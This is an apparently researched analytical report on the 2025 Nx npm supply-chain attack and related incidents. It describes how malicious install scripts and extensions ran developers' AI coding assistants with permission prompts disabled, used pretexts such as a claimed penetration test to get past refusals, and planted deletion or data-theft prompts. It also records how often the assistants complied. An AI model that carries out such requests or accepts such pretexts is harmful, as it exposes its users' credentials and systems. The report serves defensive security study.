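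The attacker seems to have been experimenting on live victims. McCarty concluded that nobody had tested the prompts properly beforehand, because they changed so quickly and the later ones did poorly in testing. The attacker could have learned from each release, since the public repositories contained the assistants' replies as well as the stolen files. No one has shown that those replies prompted the changes, but an attacker who met refusals might well claim authorization, then try a harmless-sounding request if that didn't work well either.

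### Whether this was prompt injection

The Nx attack counts as prompt injection under CrowdStrike's broad definition because Anthropic, Google and Amazon did not intend their assistants to run searches on an attacker's behalf.

The narrower definition requires untrusted text to be mixed with a trusted user's instructions. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes a clear example that Adnan Khan found. The makers of the coding assistant Cline had set up Claude Code to sort incoming reports on GitHub. Their prompt included the title of each report, so anyone could get Claude to run commands by putting instructions in a title.

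The QUIETVAULT script supplied the whole request, so its prompt was not mixed with any trusted instructions. The package was untrusted material that the developer had brought onto the machine, but no assistant had to read it and mistake its contents for instructions. npm ran the script as a program, and the script then used the assistant. The same would be true if an AI assistant had installed Nx for a developer, which Nx's maintainers mention as one of the less obvious ways the script could have started.

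The Nx attack did include a different kind of injection, two days before the malicious packages appeared. Nx's workflow inserted a title written by a stranger into a trusted command, so the server ran the title directly, without an AI model. Cline's workflow had a similar flaw, but it inserted the title into a trusted prompt.

The penetration-test prompt is closer to what CrowdStrike calls a jailbreak, an attempt to override the limits on what a model will do. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker linked to China used a similar pretext. After Gemini declined to identify weaknesses in a compromised system, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful help.

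The distinction between these techniques matters for defence because many protections against prompt injection in the narrower sense depend on separating the user's instructions from outside material. Companies can restrict what their assistants read, and AI developers can train models to ignore instructions in documents and web pages. Neither measure would have stopped QUIETVAULT, which put its request where the user's instructions normally go. Permission prompts can help against injection because the user may notice a command unrelated to the task, but QUIETVAULT had turned them off.

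A model could still refuse because of the request itself, and some did. But a refusal protected only the files that the assistant would have listed. The script took the environment variables and tokens anyway. To protect those, a company had to stop the install script from running or keep little on the machine for it to take.

### Living off the land

Security specialists call attacks that abuse trusted tools already on the victim's computer "living off the land." Google Cloud gives the example of criminals who encrypt a company's files with BitLocker, the encryption program that comes with Windows. The attacker doesn't have to bring a tool that antivirus software might recognize, and the activity can look like an administrator's normal work.

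McCarty applied the phrase to the Nx attack in an interview with Okta. It fits the assistants well because developers had installed them, logged in and given them access to their files. The searches ran on the victims' accounts, so the attacker did not need an account with an AI company. By contrast, Google's analysts think LAMEHUG probably used stolen credentials to reach its model.

"Living off the land" describes the script's use of GitHub just as well. GitHub's command-line program supplied the token, and GitHub stored the stolen data. This abuse mattered more than that of the AI assistants, because the upload depended on the token, while the theft could succeed without an assistant. The attack was still only partly living off the land, because the script itself was ordinary malware that the attacker had brought in. Google Cloud is cautious about the AI part and calls it "attempted" in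 its summary of the break-in.

This view of the attack leads to different precautions from those against prompt injection. A company can hardly block Claude Code or Gemini CLI as malicious if its developers use them every day, so it has to look at how the assistant started and what it is doing. Google Cloud recommends giving assistants the same scrutiny as administrators' command-line tools and watching for unusual activity, such as compiling long lists of sensitive files. The text of the prompt may be less revealing, because a developer might want almost everything the attacker requested in the last version.

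The surrounding events were easier to recognize, because installing a build tool does not normally involve starting an AI assistant with its permission prompts off, asking for a GitHub token or creating a public repository. When Kurmi installed one of the malicious versions in a test environment, StepSecurity's monitoring product recorded the script's request for the GitHub token and flagged its connections to GitHub as abnormal. StepSecurity was testing its own product against malware it already knew about, but the signals the product relied on would have been the same whichever prompt the attacker used.

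## What the leaked data shows about how often the assistants complied

On most machines where the malicious code ran, the AI assistants gave it nothing usable. Researchers know this because the attacker left the stolen data, including the assistants' replies, in public view. GitGuardian (2025), which searches for leaked credentials, found that assistants had written the requested list of files on 95 of the 366 machines where the code tried to use them. Wiz recorded a higher success rate but found fewer than 100 working credentials in the files the assistants had listed, while the conventional parts of the script collected more than ten times as many.

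### Why outsiders could measure the attack

Credential-stealing programs normally send stolen data to a server that only the attacker can read, so outsiders rarely learn which parts of the program worked. But the Nx attacker's uploads were public, and each one recorded which assistants the machine had and what they printed. Anyone who copied the repositories before GitHub removed them could check how the AI step went on each machine.

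GitGuardian monitors public activity on GitHub and keeps copies of files that others later delete. On 27 August 2025 it had records of 1,346 repositories with the attack's name, while GitHub still listed about ten. It found at least one secret (a password, key or token) in 1,079 of the 1,346. The company published its figures on AI assistants the next day, so they come from a quick first analysis.

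In its study published in September, Wiz put the number of users with leaked secrets at over 1,700 and collected data on more than a thousand cases. Wiz describes this sample as representative of all the victims but does not explain how it obtained these cases or why it lacks the rest.

Neither sample includes machines where the script found no GitHub token, because it could not upload anything from them. Wiz says an unknown number of other Nx users may have run the code on such machines. The repositories are also an imperfect list of victims. GitGuardian found one that contained an encoded link to Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", and 267 in which it detected no secret, even though every upload required a working token. Failed uploads and imitators could account for some of these.

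The leaks in GitGuardian's sample run from 00:32 to 15:36 on 27 August, but the company does not give a time zone. If the times are Central European, which it uses elsewhere, the first leak came about a minute after the first malicious release. If they are in UTC, the sample is missing the first two hours of the attack, when most of the releases contained the wallet prompt. Central European time is more plausible, because a package with millions of weekly downloads is unlikely to have gone two hours without a victim.

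### Who the victims were

According to GitGuardian, 85% of the infected systems ran macOS. That figure overstates how common Macs are among Nx users, because the script stopped at once on Windows. Windows machines that had installed the malicious packages could not appear in the leaked data, so the 85% is a share of only the Macs and Linux machines that uploaded something. GitGuardian suggested that the attacker had either targeted Mac users or reached the usual mix of Nx users, but did not mention the simpler explanation that the script excluded Windows.

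Most victims seem to have been individual developers at their own computers. Wiz's first post on the attack, published in late August, reports that the code often reached developers' machines through the Nx extension for Visual Studio Code and also ran on some build servers. By contrast, 59% of the machines compromised in the second wave of ShaiHulud, three months later, were build servers, according to GitGuardian. A build server is less likely than a developer's laptop to have a logged-in AI assistant, so the mix of machines affects how often such an attack can use AI.

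Much less is known about the victims' employers. *Nx Software Supply Chain Compromise* (2025), an alert from the supply chain risk firm Exiger, counts 1,100 compromised developers and 370 affected companies, or about three developers per company. The companies include software vendors, financial firms and healthcare businesses. Exiger offers the full list only to its clients and does not publish a breakdown by industry. It also does not explain how it matched developers to employers, and the average would be lower if it could not identify an employer for some of the 1,100.

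Many employers did not know they were affected. The stolen data appeared in developers' GitHub accounts, often outside the company's logs, and the notices Nx left in those repositories did not reach the people responsible for security. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organizations, and the vast majority said they had not already heard about their exposure. CrowdStrike could find affected customers through its own sensors, so its count and the researchers' samples probably overlap only partly.

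### Machines without a working assistant

The AI step could fail for many reasons, and the most common was that the machine had no assistant. Wiz found at least one of the three assistants on about half of victims' machines, and GitGuardian found one on 33%. GitGuardian took its figure as proof that the attacker had been "prescient" to focus on AI tools. By that count, the AI step was useless on two machines out of three, though a third is a lot for programs that had been on sale for only months.

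Claude Code was by far the most common assistant. Wiz reports that, of the machines with any assistant, about 15% had Gemini CLI, 5% had Amazon Q's assistant, 15% had two or more assistants, and 1% had all three. For Claude Code, it says only "the majority", but if the other figures are roughly right, the share must have been more than 90%. The overall results are therefore mainly evidence about Claude, and the figures for Amazon Q are based on a few dozen machines.

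An installed assistant could comply only if it worked without anyone at the keyboard. Some Claude accounts had run out of credit, and some assistants had missing or invalid login details. Others stopped because of errors in the settings that connect them to outside tools. Claude Code sometimes required approval to start with its permission prompts turned off, and nobody was there to give it. Wiz describes such problems as recurring but does not say how many machines they affected.

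### Refusals

Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, according to Wiz. Amazon Q's assistant, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Wiz gives no exact counts, and it is unclear whether its total for Claude includes attempts that failed before the prompt reached the model. If it does, Claude refused a larger share of the requests that reached it.

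*NX Breach*, Nichols's analysis for the security company Deepwatch, examined five of the uploads and found refusals in three. Gemini called the search for wallets and keys "extremely dangerous" and warned that it could expose the user to theft. Amazon Q declined a similar request in one reply and explained how people can find their own wallet files through the wallet program's backup function.

Amazon Q's other reply was to the prompt that claimed to be part of an authorized penetration test. The reply stated that the authorization could not be verified and that even a list of files, with nothing opened or read, could help someone gain unauthorized access. The script used the lists in exactly this way, so the reply correctly identified the danger from the prompt alone.

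These refusals gave the victims limited protection. Nichols found the victim's Gemini key in the same upload as Gemini's refusal, because the script had copied the key from the environment variables before it started the assistant. Together, the five uploads contained GitHub and npm tokens, OpenAI keys and secret keys for the payment company Stripe.

The refusal rate probably depended on which prompt a victim's machine received, but no one has published a rate for each prompt. Wiz says the phrase "penetration testing" led to refusals. But when McCarty ran the prompts on a single Mac, Claude accepted the prompt with that phrase and refused only the wallet prompt, which it refused every time. The wallet prompt was in the newest version of Nx for 82 of the 252 minutes before npm removed the malicious versions. If people installed Nx at a steady rate, and Claude always refused that prompt and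 never the others, it would have refused about a third of the time, which is not far above the rate Wiz found. The pattern McCarty saw could therefore explain most of the refusals, though the reply from Amazon Q shows that a Claude model sometimes refused the penetration-test prompt too.

### Searches in the wrong place

Some assistants accepted the request and still found nothing of value. By default, Gemini CLI limits some of its functions to the workspace, the folder in which the user starts it, and Wiz found that this limit caused almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts to fail. The limit could also prevent Gemini from saving its results where the attacker wanted them. In one of McCarty's tests, Gemini could not write to the temporary folder named in the prompt, so it saved the list in the project's folder, where the script would not have looked for it.

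All three assistants started in the folder that held Nx, because npm runs an install script from inside the package's own folder. In many cases they searched only there, and the script then uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless files, all of them part of Nx and available to anyone who downloads it. An assistant that searched only this folder had still complied with the attacker, and a count of uploaded files would include the files it found, but the victim lost nothing.

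Refusals probably caused a minority of the failures, although GitGuardian suggested that they explained many of the missing lists and called them a possibly unintended but valuable security control. The list was missing on 271 of the 366 machines. If assistants had refused on a quarter of the 366, in line with Wiz's figure for Claude, refusals would account for about 90 of the 271. Login problems, workspace limits, timeouts and similar faults would account for the other two-thirds. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate from one sample to another, but it suggests that poor testing hindered the attacker more than the models' safety training did. An attacker who fixed those faults could expect better results from the same models.

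### Why the two studies differ

Wiz concluded that the AI step succeeded in "under a quarter of cases", which is close to GitGuardian's 26%, but the two shares have different denominators. GitGuardian's is 95 of the 366 machines that had an assistant. Wiz found leaked files in 250 of more than a thousand cases, so it appears to have divided by all its cases, including those without an assistant.

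| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 1,000 cases | 1,079 repositories with a secret |
| Machines with an assistant | About 50% | 33% |
| What counts as success | The script uploaded files from an assistant's list | An assistant wrote the list |
| Successes | 250 | 95 |
| Successes as a share of all machines | Just under 25% | About 9% |
| Successes as a share of machines with an assistant | Just under 50% | 26% |

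(Wiz does not report the last figure in its column. It follows from the 250 cases if half of its sample had an assistant. GitGuardian does not state the total behind its 33%, but 366 is about a third of 1,079.)

On a like-for-like basis, Wiz found a success rate almost twice as high as GitGuardian's among machines with an assistant, and almost three times as high overall. The two firms' definitions of success cannot explain the gap. The script needed a list before it could upload any files from it, so GitGuardian's test should have been easier to pass. Repeated infections explain only a little of the gap, since Wiz's 250 cases involved 225 different users.

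The difference most likely comes from the samples. Each script recorded which assistants it found, so two companies reading the same uploads should have agreed on how many machines had one. They got 33% and 50%, which suggests that they read different uploads or that GitGuardian's total included some with incomplete data. GitGuardian also had about a day for its analysis, while Wiz had longer and examined the files themselves. Neither company has published machine-by-machine data or commented on the other's figures.

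Wiz's result deserves somewhat more weight for these reasons, but GitGuardian's still matters because it gives exact counts, while Wiz mostly gives rounded shares. Together, the two results suggest that an assistant helped the script in some way on 9% to 25% of the machines that uploaded data. The share where an assistant exposed something sensitive must have been lower, because many lists contained only Nx's own files.

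### What the attacker gained from the assistants

The assistants' lists led the script to over 20,000 files in Wiz's sample, an average of 80 for each of the 250 cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 different secrets in those files that still worked, less than one for every 200 files. Most were keys for AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's or cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's.

The script's conventional steps collected far more secrets than the AI step. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets across all the uploads, about half of which still worked when it checked. Wiz reported more than a thousand working GitHub tokens in its first post. Counting only working secrets, the AI step contributed less than a tenth of the total. Its share may be even smaller, because developers often load the keys in their configuration files into environment variables, which the script copied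 anyway.

The largest group of secrets were tokens that GitHub issues to applications. A likely reason is that the script took a token on each machine from GitHub's command-line program, which uses tokens of this type. GitGuardian was surprised by the finding and attributed it to a GitHub application that Nx offers its users, which is a less likely explanation.

These counts may understate what the assistants exposed. Researchers usually test a token by presenting it to the service that issued it, but SSH keys are harder to test because a key does not show which server it opens. SSH keys are also among the few things the script could steal only with an assistant's help, and neither company says how many it found. One cloud key with broad permissions could also do a company more harm than dozens of expired or restricted tokens, so the small number does not mean that the harm was small for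 every victim.

The attacker apparently got little or no cryptocurrency. As of September 2025, Wiz had seen no successful cryptocurrency-related data theft. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* lists wallets among the data uploaded from victims' machines, but gives no count or example. It may be describing what the code was designed to look for, as several early reports did. Wiz's account is stronger evidence because Wiz had examined the uploaded files.

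Wiz's finding also fits the way the attack developed. Only the first prompt mentioned wallets, and the attacker soon replaced it. Most of the machines with an assistant had Claude, which refused the first prompt every time in McCarty's tests. Gemini usually accepted it, but few victims had Gemini. Many wallet programs also encrypt the keys with the owner's password, so a stolen wallet file is often of no immediate use.

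No theft of cryptocurrency appears to have been traced to the Nx attack since then. The closest case is the theft of about $8.5 million through Trust Wallet's browser extension, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in December. Trust Wallet said the likely cause was the second wave of Shai-Hulud, which had exposed GitHub secrets belonging to the company's developers, including a key that let the thief publish a malicious version of the extension. That explanation involves a different set of npm packages from the Nx attack and no AI assistant. Some Nx victims could still have lost money without knowing why, because a victim can't tell from an emptied wallet how the thief got the key.

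### An illustration for CrowdStrike's 90 customers

The leaked data can show a plausible range for how many of the 90 or more CrowdStrike customers had an assistant that complied, but it cannot establish the exact number.

In GitGuardian's sample, assistants complied on 95 of 1,079 machines, or 8.8%. At that rate, if each of the 90 customers had one infected machine, an assistant would have complied at about eight of them.

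The number rises if customers had several infected machines, because one compliant assistant is enough. If the chance of success on each machine is p, and a customer has n machines with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five machines and an 8.8% chance on each, that is 37%, or about 33 customers. The table also shows results for three machines, close to the average in Exiger's data, and for a 25% chance on each machine, slightly more than Wiz found.

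| Infected machines per customer | Customers with a compliant assistant, at 8.8% | Customers with a compliant assistant, at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 23 |
| 3 | 22 | 52 |
| 5 | 33 | 69 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that all customers had the same number of infected machines, but a few large companies probably had many and most had one or two. It also counts every list as compliance, even lists that named only Nx's own files.

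The assumption that machines succeed or fail independently is especially doubtful, because colleagues tend to use the same assistant with the same settings, and a company may have banned such tools altogether. If all the machines at a customer had the same outcome, the results would stay at eight and 23 customers however many machines each one had.

CrowdStrike's customers may also differ from the victims in the leaked data. CrowdStrike's count could include Windows computers and machines without a GitHub token, which the researchers never saw. Its software may also have interrupted the script on some machines before an assistant could reply. These differences would lower the numbers in the table. But companies that pay for CrowdStrike may employ more developers and buy AI subscriptions for more of them, which would raise the numbers.

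Even with the lowest figures, assistants probably complied at some of CrowdStrike's customers, but no combination in the table comes close to the press release's figure of more than 90.

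## What attackers did with the stolen credentials

Less than two days after the first malicious release of Nx, someone used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. In the one breach that investigators have described in detail, an intruder started with one developer's GitHub token and gained administrator rights over a company's cloud systems within 72 hours. The malicious script could steal the tokens used in both cases without help from an AI assistant.

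### Private repositories made public

A stolen GitHub token can let a thief change a repository's settings as well as read its contents. According to Wiz's first post, an automated program went through victims' accounts from about 16:00 UTC on 28 August to 02:00 the next morning, making private repositories public and renaming them "s1ngularity-repository-" followed by five random letters. Wiz later found that the attacker connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and used a Python script that handled one repository at a time.

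Companies keep unpublished code in private repositories, where developers often leave passwords and keys because they expect no outsider to see them. Wiz found thousands of working credentials in the exposed repositories, more than 700 of which belonged to a single organization. Anyone, including thieves unconnected to the Nx attack, could copy the contents of these repositories if they found them before GitHub removed them.

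Wiz and GitGuardian give different counts of the repositories the attacker exposed. Wiz's running total rose from 3,000 on the evening of 28 August to 5,500 the next afternoon. In its September study, Wiz put the total at over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organizations. GitGuardian had already counted 10,767 in its 29 August update.

The gap most likely comes from a difference in counting methods. Timing cannot explain it, since Wiz published the lower figure later. GitGuardian monitors the records GitHub publishes each time a repository becomes public, so it could have counted repositories that their owners or GitHub hid again within minutes. Wiz does not explain how it counted, but it gives its totals as minimums. GitGuardian's method could also overcount a little, for example if an owner made a repository private and the attacker's script exposed it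 again. The true number is probably between the two, and closer to GitGuardian's.

GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of the repositories, and 11,168 of them still worked. That is about ten times the number of working secrets it had found in the script's original uploads, though the comparison is rough because GitGuardian removed duplicates from the earlier count and does not say whether it did so here. Most of the known exposure therefore came from what the attacker later did with GitHub tokens, and very little came from the files that AI assistants had listed.

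Wiz describes a third phase, which began on the evening of 31 August. Two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories belonging to one organization, which Wiz does not name. This time the repository names ended in "_bak", a common label for a backup, and the description read "S1ngularity". SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* gives a total of 7,200 repositories for the whole attack, the sum of Wiz's figures for the second and third phases. That total would be too high if some of the 500 were copies of repositories that the attacker had already exposed.

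It is unclear whether the person who attacked Nx also carried out the later phases. The stolen tokens had been public for about eight hours, long enough for others to download them, and in its first post Wiz attributed the second phase only to "an attacker". The repository names suggest it was the same person, but anyone who saw the first uploads could have imitated the names.

It is also unclear why the attackers made the repositories public, since a thief with a working token can copy a private repository. Exposing them first could have let the attackers download them without using the victims' accounts, which would leave less evidence of who took what.

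### How long the stolen tokens kept working

The second phase was possible because hardly anyone had revoked the stolen tokens. GitHub began hiding the repositories that held the stolen data on the morning of 27 August, but the leaked tokens still worked until their owners or GitHub revoked them. Wiz tested the GitHub tokens in its sample over the following days.

| When Wiz tested the tokens | Share of leaked GitHub tokens still valid |
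|---|---|
| Morning of 28 August (UTC) | Almost 90% |
| Evening of 29 August | Almost 80% |
| After GitHub's mass revocation, by the evening of 30 August | About 5% |

The share of stolen tokens that still worked fell by only about ten percentage points over a day and a half, while victims were largely left to revoke their own. GitHub then revoked most of the rest within a day. Many owners probably did nothing because they did not know about the theft, as GitGuardian suggested at the time. The main burst of exposures had ended more than 12 hours before GitHub acted.

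The mass revocation did not end the attack either. The third phase began a day later, so the attacker must still have had working access to at least two accounts. GitHub also could not cancel the cloud keys and database passwords in the exposed repositories, because other companies had issued them or the victims had set them up.

npm tokens lasted longer. When Wiz published its study in September, over 40% of the leaked ones still worked, almost 100 in all. GitHub owns npm, and Wiz does not explain why so many survived. Each one potentially allowed a thief to do to another package what the attacker had done to Nx.

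### The UNC6426 breach, day by day

Mandiant investigated a breach in which an intruder destroyed part of a client's production systems. Google Cloud, which published the case without naming the client, calls the intruder UNC6426, a label for a cluster of activity that its analysts have not tied to a known group. It tracks UNC6426 separately from whoever attacked Nx.

On the first day, an employee opened a code editor that had the Nx Console extension. The extension fetched an update that ran the QUIETVAULT malware, which uploaded the employee's GitHub token to a public repository. Later that day, someone used the token to make the first unauthorized requests to the company's GitHub account.

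Two days after the infection, UNC6426 began exploring the company's repositories with Nord Stream, a tool that extracts secrets from build pipelines. A build pipeline is the automated system that tests a company's code and installs it on live servers, which requires powerful credentials. Nord Stream submits its own jobs to the pipeline and collects the secrets those jobs can access. This gave UNC6426 the credentials of a service account, an account used by a program rather than a person.

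The company ran its live systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which it had set up to trust its GitHub pipeline through a standard called OpenID Connect. A job proves to AWS that it comes from the company's pipeline and receives temporary credentials in return, so the company doesn't have to store a permanent cloud key that a thief could steal. But AWS cannot distinguish a job started by an employee from one started by an intruder. Three days after the infection, UNC6426 used the service account to obtain temporary credentials.

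Those credentials came with a role, a set of permissions meant for installing software. The company had given this role more permissions than it needed, including permission to create new roles. UNC6426 used it to create a role with full administrator rights.

| What the intruder gained | What the company's systems trusted |
|---|---|
| Code running on an employee's computer | The newest version of Nx, which an editor extension fetched automatically |
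| Access to the company's GitHub account | Anyone who held the employee's token |
| A service account's credentials | Jobs that the holder of that token submitted to the pipeline |
| Temporary access to AWS | Any suitable job from the company's pipeline |
| Administrator rights in AWS | A software-installation role that could create more powerful roles |

Only the first of these failures involved Nx. The others existed before the attack, and a thief who had phished the employee's token could have exploited them in the same way.

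Using its administrator access, UNC6426 copied files from the company's cloud storage, shut down live servers and databases, and decrypted the keys its applications used. It also renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories, starting each name with "s1ngularity-repository-", and made them public. The company noticed the intruder three days after the infection and quickly removed the unauthorized access. Google does not say what alerted the company, but the server shutdowns would have been easy to notice.

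Google withholds the dates to protect its client, but the prompt it reproduces comes from the last malicious versions of Nx, which were available for about two hours early on 27 August (UTC). If the infection happened then, UNC6426 reached AWS on about 30 August, around the time of GitHub's mass revocation. By then the intruder also had the service account, so revoking the employee's token might no longer have been enough. The new repository names match those of the second phase, which suggests that UNC6426 carried out that phase, though Google does not make that connection.

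### What the AI assistant contributed

Google Cloud's report is inconsistent about how much the AI assistant contributed. In the main text, Google Cloud writes that QUIETVAULT used the assistant on the employee's computer "to attempt to perform enumeration", meaning to list what was there, but does not say whether the attempt worked or what it found. In the accompanying diagram, the malware obtains GitHub and npm keys with the help of "AI that assisted with identifying files of interest". Google Cloud goes further in the executive summary, where it writes that language models automated both the theft of credentials and the move to full control of the cloud, although the heading above describes the use of AI as "attempted".

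The main text best matches the malicious code, because the script took a GitHub token without the assistant's help and needed one to upload anything. The stolen data from this computer did appear on GitHub, so the script must have had a working token whatever the assistant did. But Wiz writes in a short summary of the UNC6426 case that the malware used the AI tool to harvest GitHub tokens, which conflicts with Wiz's own study of the attack.

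The assistant could still have played some part. Google calls the stolen credential a personal access token. Developers create these tokens by hand and sometimes paste them into configuration files, where an assistant's search could have found a copy. The employee may also have had a second token with wider access in such a file. Google's analysts do not report either, and the simpler explanation is that UNC6426 used the token the script had taken directly.

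Google's detailed account describes no use of AI after the first day. UNC6426 used Nord Stream to get the service account and the temporary AWS credentials, and became an administrator through an ordinary AWS feature for setting up cloud resources. The case therefore does not support the executive summary's claim that language models helped with the move into the cloud. Based on the published evidence, the breach would probably have happened the same way if the employee had never installed an AI assistant.

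### How far the case represents other victims

The UNC6426 case shows that the Nx attack led to serious damage for at least one company, and that a victim had little time to respond. A company that learned of the theft on the fourth day, sooner than some of the companies Wiz contacted did, could already have lost its production servers.

This case cannot show how often such attacks happened. Companies hire Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, and Google chose this case as a "classic example" of a pipeline with too much access. A victim whose token gave access to only a few hobby projects would not have appeared in such a report. Most of the steps also depended on this company's settings. An intruder would have needed another route if the installation role could not create administrators.

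Google's wider figures suggest that such breaches were a small part of Mandiant's work. In the second half of 2025, attackers got in through software supply chain compromises in 3% of the cases Mandiant handled involving cloud and online business services. Google does not give the number of cases, and it might have counted some intrusions that began with a leaked Nx token under stolen credentials, which accounted for 21%.

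Nothing published indicates whether the company was one of CrowdStrike's 90 customers, and its losses are no guide to theirs.

### Other victims

The best-documented further damage came from the first wave of Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm on 15 September 2025. If the program found an npm token on a developer's machine, it published infected versions of every package the token could reach. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) calls the outbreak "directly downstream" of the Nx attack because the first infected packages included several from known Nx victims. ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) adds that the attacker used npm tokens leaked in the Nx attack, and probably also leaked GitHub tokens to obtain more. This is plausible given how many npm tokens were still valid.

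Wiz initially found 36 GitHub users whose secrets the program had published and eight whose private repositories it had made public. The number of infected packages passed 100. Aikido's *s1ngularity nx attackers strike again* attributes the outbreak to the people who attacked Nx, citing the same hasty style of theft and exposure of private repositories. These similarities are weaker evidence than the tokens, and even those do not identify the attacker, because anyone could have downloaded them in August.

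Shai-Hulud searched for credentials with TruffleHog, a program that recognizes passwords and keys by their format. Wiz does not report any use of victims' AI assistants, although it thinks a model may have written part of the code. If the same people were responsible, they apparently decided within three weeks that a conventional scanner was better.

Wiz's list of packages infected by the Shai-Hulud worm includes 12 with CrowdStrike's name. A CrowdStrike spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *First npm worm "Shai-Hulud" released in supply chain attack* said that the company's Falcon sensor did not use the packages and that customers remained protected. Their infection doesn't show that CrowdStrike lost tokens in the Nx attack, since the worm could have reached the company through some other infected package.

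Two other companies disclosed breaches from the same weeks that resemble the Nx cases, but neither is a confirmed Nx victim. Kiln (2025), which manages cryptocurrency holdings for institutions, traced a theft from one of its customers to an engineer's stolen GitHub token. The thief used the token to run jobs in Kiln's build pipeline and collect cloud credentials, much as UNC6426 did, and had altered Kiln's software by 31 August. But Kiln found no conclusive evidence of how the thief got the token, and this intruder was very stealthy, whereas UNC6426 made its victim's code public. The Canadian investment firm Wealthsimple discovered a breach on 30 August and blamed a compromised third-party software package, which it did not name, according to SecurityWeek's *Fintech Firm Wealthsimple Says Supply Chain Attack Resulted in Data Breach*. GitHub is not a confirmed victim either. It lost about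 3,800 internal repositories in 2026 through a malicious version of the Nx Console extension, a separate attack that the SANS Internet Storm Center describes.

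## Other incidents in which attackers used victims' own AI tools

Attackers wrote prompts for other people's AI assistants both before and after the Nx attack. Six weeks earlier, an intruder added a prompt to Amazon's coding extension that told the assistant to delete users' files. In February 2026, an attacker hid prompts in an extension for the security scanner Trivy. The same month, someone published an unauthorized version of the coding assistant Cline, using a token apparently stolen through instructions that an AI tool had read. None of these three attacks has a published toll close to that of the Nx attack. CrowdStrike has not published another count of organizations whose AI tools attackers tried to use.

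| Incident | AI tool | How the instructions reached it | What they sought | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Amazon Q's command-line assistant | Code in the extension was meant to send them | Deletion of files and cloud resources | None, because the code failed |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q | An install script sent them | A list of files likely to hold secrets | Over 2,000 leaked credentials, few of them through AI |
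| Trivy extension, February 2026 | Several coding assistants | Code in the extension sent them | Collection and publication of sensitive data | No victims publicly identified |
| Cline, early 2026 | Claude Code, sorting reports from the public | The tool read them in a report's title | Commands that would expose publishing tokens | An unauthorized release with about 4,000 downloads |

### The deletion prompt in Amazon Q's extension

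Amazon Q's extension puts Amazon's coding assistant inside Visual Studio Code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July 2025 and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in Amazon's build system had the wrong permissions, which let the intruder add code to the project. The release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July.

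The added code contained a prompt telling the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the story and published part of the prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes code designed to call Amazon Q's command-line assistant when the extension started. The assistant would have received the prompt as if the user had typed it. This method was closer to the Nx attack's than to prompt injection, which is what SC Media called it.

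The code never reached the assistant because it contained a syntax error. AWS inspected it and concluded that it had changed nothing in customers' systems. Amazon had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 could check whether the code ran. It is unclear whether the error was an accident. The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that much worse damage had been possible. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the hacker had wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem, and judged that it had not.

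The extension had more than 964,000 installations in total, but it is unknown how many received version 1.84.0. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) nevertheless counts nearly a million users as exposed to potential harm, a figure even less informative than CrowdStrike's 90. The entry, which an AI system wrote, also attributes the prevention of damage to "safeguards", whereas AWS attributes it to the syntax error. If the code had worked, the safety of users' files would have depended on whether Amazon Q refused the request.

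### The prompts in Trivy's extension

The closest parallel to the Nx attack involved the Visual Studio Code extension for Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to HEAL Security's *Threat Actors Exploit OpenVSX Aqua Trivy*, someone uploaded two malicious versions of the extension on 27 and 28 February 2026 to Open VSX, an alternative to Microsoft's extension marketplace.

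The attackers got in with a stolen GitHub token. The technical blogger Stéphane Robert reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's audit logs. Just after midnight UTC on 27 February, someone opened a pull request, which started Trivy's automated checks, and closed it immediately. Unauthorized activity with the token began about 12 hours later. This order suggests that the pull request exposed the token, much as a pull request had exposed Nx's token six months earlier.

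Van der Zee and Burckhardt found in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX in Aqua Trivy* that the extension started AI coding assistants on the developer's machine in highly permissive modes and told them to inspect the system. The malicious code was missing from the project's public repository, so a developer who read the source on GitHub before installing the extension would not have seen it. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) adds that the attacker refined the code in the second version. The Nx attacker had also revised the prompts between releases.

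In the Nx attack, the assistants only listed files for an ordinary script to steal, but in the Trivy attack they apparently had to carry out most of the theft. *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes code designed to use a local AI agent to collect sensitive information and send it out. OSV's entry says the plan was to publish the data through a GitHub repository. If the extension had no conventional code for stealing credentials, a refusal by the assistant would have stopped the theft, but it could not have done so in the Nx attack. The Trivy attack therefore fits CrowdStrike's phrase about exploiting legitimate AI tools better than the event behind the phrase does.

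There is much less evidence that the attack worked. These descriptions cover what the code was built to do, and no data stolen through the extension appears to have been found. The attacker meant to publish the data on GitHub, so an absence of public repositories would suggest the attack failed, but an assistant might have created private ones instead.

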